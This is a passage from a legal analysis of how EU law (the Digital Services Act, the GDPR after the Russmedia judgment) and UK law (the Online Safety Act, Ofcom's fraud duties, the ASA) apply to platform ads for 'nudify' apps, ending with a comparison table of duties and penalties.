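Neither the EU nor the UK protects platforms as broadly as Section 230 does. In the EU, a platform can become liable for an ad once it knows the ad is illegal, and the European Commission can fine the largest platforms for managing the risks badly. The UK allows larger fines, but its online safety law may not cover nudify ads, because most of it concerns content from "users" and it is unclear whether advertisers count as users.

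### When a platform in the EU loses its protection

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, exempts a company from liability for content that it stores for other people. The company keeps the exemption if it doesn't know that the content is illegal, or if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it after finding out. In a claim for damages, the company can also lose the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent.

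A company also loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the content. In *Google France* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that Google did not lose its protection merely because advertisers paid it, but said that its role in writing an ad or choosing the keywords could matter. A year later, the Court held that eBay could lose the exemption by helping sellers improve or promote their offers. A platform whose AI tool wrote "Undress anyone" for an advertiser would be more likely to lose the exemption than one that showed a finished video, much as in the American *Bouck* case.

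A platform doesn't lose its protection from liability just because it reviews ads, since Article 7 covers companies that look for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Article 8 prevents governments from ordering platforms to monitor everything they store.

A platform often learns about an illegal ad from a notice. Anyone can send one, including a researcher with no connection to the person in the picture. That researcher could not demand removal under the American Take It Down Act. The notice must identify the ad and explain why it is illegal. The platform is then treated as knowing about the illegal ad if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The sender normally has to give a name and email address, but not when reporting CSAM.

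Once the EU's ban on nudify tools took effect, it became much easier to explain why an ad for one is illegal. The ban does not mention advertising, but the DSA defines illegal content to include information that breaks the law because of the product or service it relates to, and an ad offering a banned tool very probably meets that definition.

A platform that loses the exemption is liable only if the victim has a claim under national law and shows that the ad harmed her.

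### What the Digital Services Act requires for ads

Article 26 requires a platform to tell viewers on whose behalf it is showing an ad, who paid for it if that was somebody else, and the main reasons they are seeing it. Payer names such as "ddd" hardly meet this requirement. But the article doesn't specify how a platform must check the names, so Meta could argue that it complied by asking the advertiser and displaying the answer.

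Article 28 bans ads based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the viewer is under 18. The ban covers only how ads are targeted, so a platform could show the same ad to every user in France, including 14-year-olds, without breaking it. Platforms also do not have to collect extra data to work out users' ages, so a boy who registered as 19 gets little protection. The article's broader duty to keep minors safe is a better basis for acting against sexual ads.

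Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the Apple and Google app stores. At least once a year, these companies must assess serious risks from their services, such as illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. The assessment must cover their advertising systems, and the companies must take reasonable measures to reduce the risks they identify.

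These duties suit nudify ads better than the rules on individual notices do, because the Commission can rely on a pattern. Meta ran many ads for advertisers that Indicator had already reported, which is strong evidence of weak precautions whether or not anyone reported each ad.

Article 39 makes the same companies keep their ads in a public archive until a year after each ad last ran. Each entry must include the ad, the advertiser, the payer, the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached in each country. If the platform removes an ad as illegal or against its rules, it must replace the ad's content and both names in the archive with the reason for removal. Investigators should therefore record the payer before they report an ad.

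The reason given for removing an ad must also be accurate, so the Commission could ask whether Meta complied with Article 39 when it mislabelled removed ads containing CSAM.

### The Commission's cases

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million partly because of failings in its ad archive. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that the Commission found the archive insufficiently transparent and unreliably available, which kept researchers from examining the ads properly. The other breaches concerned X's misleading blue checkmarks and researchers' access to public data. The proceedings began on 18 December 2023, according to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X may face periodic penalties on top of the fine if it doesn't comply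 with the decision, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

Without a reliable archive, nobody can tell whether X runs fewer nudify ads than Meta or outsiders just can't find them.

TikTok settled a similar case without a fine. The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over its ad archive in May 2025 and accepted binding commitments from the company that December, with deadlines of two to twelve months, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The last deadlines should fall in December 2026. A complete archive would help settle disputes such as the one over Copyleaks' latest examples.

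The case closest to nudify ads concerns scams. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from millions of scam ads, which had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists two main failures. Meta did not properly assess the risk, which remained largely unchanged over its first four annual reports. It also failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam ads, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them.

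Investigators have described very similar failures with nudify ads, including empty Facebook pages, repeated uploads and rejected reports. The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers, train its reviewers better and make it easier to report many ads at once. Verifying every advertiser would also help curb nudify ads.

But the findings are provisional and don't cover sexual ads. Meta can reply before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover. The Commission took more than two and a half years to reach this preliminary view after opening proceedings in April 2024. It has also investigated how Meta and TikTok protect minors, but mainly looked at addictive design and age checks.

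### The Russmedia judgment

Data-protection law may provide a way around the hosting exemption. On 1 August 2018, somebody posted an ad on a Romanian classifieds site claiming that a woman was offering sexual services. It used her photos and phone number without her permission, according to SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* (2025). Russmedia Digital, which runs the site, removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

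Under the hosting rules, Russmedia had a good defence because it acted as soon as it knew. The woman also relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which places duties on a "controller", an organisation that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to use personal data. On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice held that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the ad, although somebody else had written it. Russmedia published ads for its own commercial purposes, and its terms let it copy and alter them and pass them on to partners.

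The GDPR gives extra protection to data about a person's sex life, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) held that this applies even when the information is false. Under the judgment, an online marketplace must identify ads that contain sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. *Data protection* (2025), a notice from Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC), explains that the marketplace must otherwise refuse the ad. The hosting exemption doesn't excuse a marketplace from these duties.

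Lawyers disagree about how new the Russmedia judgment is. The legal blog WSGR Data Advisor calls it a departure from long-standing case law on hosting. The lawyer Radlanski argues in *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* that the Court combined principles it had already established, and that the judgment changes the duties of marketplaces and other platforms with user content. Woods (2025), a British law professor, notes that some commentators question how far the judgment applies beyond its facts.

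The ruling formally concerned the older e-Commerce Directive. In *GDPR liability of online marketplaces for user-published advertisements*, the law firm Matheson says it thinks the DSA's exemption gives no more protection against GDPR duties than the Directive's. That is probably right, because the DSA leaves the GDPR's rules intact.

The Court's reasoning seems to apply even better to Meta's advertising business than to a classifieds site, because Meta earns its revenue from the ads, reviews them before they run and helps decide who sees them. Meta could answer that the Court relied on the particular terms of a site that accepted anonymous ads, and that the advertiser chooses the picture and much of the audience.

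Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* questions whether small companies and platforms with very many ads can carry out such checks. If a platform receives a million ads a day and its software selects 1% that may contain sensitive data, staff must check 10,000 ads. At five minutes each, that would take about 104 people working eight-hour days. Meta can afford this far more easily than a small classifieds site can, so the objection is weaker against the platforms that run most of the known nudify ads. An advertiser can also claim that a real woman in its ad is AI-generated, which is a harder problem because the platform may have no way to tell.

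The *Russmedia* judgment would be most useful to a girl whose face appears in a sexual ad. The ad's sexual content is false, but the judgment suggests that this doesn't matter. She could claim compensation under the GDPR even if she had no account on the platform, and a regulator could fine the platform up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The judgment is harder to apply to a typical nudify ad. A photo of a clothed woman isn't in itself information about her sex life, although her lawyer could argue that adding the words "Undress anyone" makes it so. Pheon's character has no data-protection rights because she isn't a real person.

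### Whether an advertiser is a "user" in the UK

UK courts can take *Russmedia* into account but don't have to follow it. The main British law on platforms is the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which requires social media and search companies to reduce the risks from illegal content and from content harmful to children. On social media, these duties apply to user-generated content. Ofcom's *Annex 2* (2026) defines this as content that a user generates, uploads or shares on the service and that other users may encounter there.

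The Online Safety Act 2023 expressly excludes paid ads from the general duties on search engines. It is much less clear whether the Act also excludes them from the general duties on social media. An early draft did, but the government removed that exclusion when it added separate duties on fraudulent ads. Woods and Antoniou (2026), in *Advertising and the Online Safety Act 2023*, show that the resulting text can be read either way.

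On the broad reading, an advertiser is a user. The Act's definition of a user excludes people acting in the course of the platform's own business, such as its employees, but does not mention advertisers. Ordinary users also see ads and posts in the same feed. If this reading is correct, social media companies have had to deal with all kinds of illegal ads since March 2025, including ads for deepfake pornography, and their duties to protect children from pornography, in force since July 2025, also cover ads.

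On the narrow reading, an advertiser that buys space isn't using the social network in the relevant sense, so the general duties don't apply to its ads. This reading is closer to what the government intended. It also fits better with the separate fraud duties, which on social media apply only to ads that are not user-generated content. If every advertiser were a user, those duties would cover very little. Woods and Antoniou point out that the general duties also cover fraud, so the broad reading would not leave people much less protected. But this doesn't explain why Parliament would have added largely redundant duties.

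Ofcom's published documents appear to follow the narrow reading. Its July 2026 proposals on fraud, for example, distinguish paid ads from user-generated content. A court could still reject that reading.

Woods and Antoniou explain that, under the narrow reading, no general safety duty in the Act would require a social network to prevent or remove an ad containing CSAM. The platform could still commit a crime by knowingly distributing it, but Ofcom could not treat its failure to stop the ad as a breach of those duties.

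The distinction also produces odd results for less serious ads. The general duties can apply when a developer pays an influencer to post a video praising its nudify app, but not when the developer pays Instagram to show the same video as an ad. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. If advertisers aren't users, those measures needn't cover paid ads.

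Ads still matter indirectly. When companies assess risks to children, Ofcom expects them to consider whether advertising revenue gives them a reason to recommend harmful content. But it says the Act gives it no power to ban advertising based on surveillance of users.

### The duties on fraudulent ads

The separate duties will apply to the largest social networks and search engines, which each have at least seven million monthly users in the UK. These companies will have to use proportionate systems to prevent people from seeing fraudulent ads, limit how long the ads stay up, and remove them swiftly once the company knows about them. Telecompaper's *Ofcom publishes proposals to tackle scam adverts and improve user-to-user platform safety* puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

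An ad counts as fraudulent only if it amounts to one of the listed fraud or financial offences. Offering to undress people in photos is not on the list, but lying to customers about a product for financial gain can be fraud. A platform would therefore have to act against an ad for a fake nudify app that takes customers' money and produces nothing. The fraud duties would not cover an honest ad for a working app, even though the girls whose photos are uploaded to it deserve more protection than the fake app's customers.

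The duties are not yet enforceable. In Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026), the regulator proposes that platforms should:

- check that people who open advertising accounts work for the businesses they name
- ban advertisers that post fraudulent ads and stop them from returning
- test their AI tools for making ads
- give expert organisations a dedicated way to report fraud
- provide an ad library that helps experts find fraudulent ads

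Ofcom plans to publish its final decisions by mid-2027. It acknowledges that the measures could be expensive but thinks the scale of the harm justifies the cost. No major platform has all of the measures in place.

Some of these measures could reduce nudify advertising as a side effect. A developer that can't open an account under a false name can't easily advertise any app, and investigators could search a better ad library for nudify apps as well as scams. The bans and the expert reporting channel would help less, because a platform could limit both to fraud.

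Ofcom also explains that platforms may not solve the problem themselves, because removing bad ads reduces their revenue while most of the harm falls on the people who are misled. Platforms probably have even less incentive to remove nudify ads. A scam victim may complain or leave the platform, but a girl whose classmate undresses her in a photo may never learn that an ad was involved.

### What is left to the ASA, and the plans for reform

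On the narrow reading, the ASA is the main body that judges nudify ads in the UK, and it depends on voluntary cooperation. It told a government consultation in 2022 that its remit was almost entirely limited to rule-breaking by legitimate advertisers, and that it had neither the mandate nor the resources to deal with criminals.

Platforms' voluntary cooperation with the ASA's alert system for scam ads has been uneven. Woods and Antoniou cite figures from February 2025 showing that platforms responded to 71% of alerts within 48 hours, responded to 16% later, and never responded to 13%.

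The UK has also given up some of its powers. Until July 2025, video-sharing platforms established in the UK had to follow statutory rules on advertising, including a requirement that their terms ban ads for prohibited products. The Online Safety Act, which replaced those rules, has no equivalent ones.

Boris Johnson's government began a much wider review, the Online Advertising Programme. The Labour government extended it for a year from December 2024, but so far it has produced mainly a taskforce and a voluntary charter on fraud. In June 2025 a minister told Parliament only that the government would "continue to monitor the regulatory framework". On 1 December 2026 the Home Office and the Treasury backed Ofcom's proposals on fraudulent ads (Business Quarter, *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny*, 2026), but their support doesn't extend the duties to nudify ads.

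Woods and Antoniou suggest that Ofcom adopt the broad reading in its guidance on illegal content. This would be quicker and need no new law, but a platform could challenge it in court and might well win. An amendment stating that the general duties cover paid ads would be safer. It should include search engines, since the broad reading can't overcome their express exemption.

### The same nudify ad in both systems

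The table applies the EU and UK systems to the "Undress anyone" ad used earlier to compare the American routes. Meta left the ad up after a researcher reported it, and a boy later used the app on a classmate's photo.

| Law | Who must act | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, hosting rules | The platform | Once it knows that the ad is illegal | Liability under national law |
| DSA, risk duties | The largest platforms | Continuously, with an assessment at least once a year | 6% of worldwide turnover |
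| GDPR after *Russmedia* | The platform, if the judgment extends to it | Before publication, if the ad contains sensitive data about a real person | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Online Safety Act, general duties | Social networks, if advertisers are users | Continuously, and swiftly once aware of an illegal ad | £18 million or 10% of global revenue |
| Online Safety Act, fraud duties | The largest social networks and search engines | After Ofcom's code takes effect, if the ad is fraudulent | £18 million or 10% of global revenue |
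| CAP Code | The advertiser, with voluntary help from platforms | After a complaint or the ASA's own monitoring | No fine |

In the EU, Meta would probably lose the hosting exemption if the researcher had explained in the report that the app was a banned tool and Meta still left the ad up. The Commission wouldn't fine Meta over a single ad, but it could use the rejected report as evidence that Meta's precautions were inadequate. For a platform with a worldwide turnover of €200 billion, the maximum fine under the DSA would be €12 billion.

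In the UK, the same report might not give Meta a duty to act under the Online Safety Act. If advertisers count as users under the Act, Meta would have to remove the ad swiftly, provided the ad amounted to an offence such as offering to supply a nudify tool. If they don't, the Act's maximum fine of £18 million or 10% of revenue wouldn't apply. The researcher could complain to the ASA, which would probably uphold the complaint, but long after the boy had made the image.

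Neither system helps the classmate much. The DSA lets a service's users seek compensation for damage caused by a platform's breach, but she might not use Instagram, and even if she does, she would have to prove that the boy found the app through the ad. *Russmedia* doesn't help her because her photo wasn't in the ad. The woman whose photo was in the ad has a better claim under data-protection law if she never agreed to its use.

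Both systems are also weak on ads inside mobile games, such as Pheon's. A game isn't normally a social network or a search engine, so the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover an ad that an outside network places in it. An ordinary game also doesn't count as an online platform under the DSA, though some ad companies might. An advertiser rejected by Instagram could therefore move to an ad network and face far fewer legally required checks.
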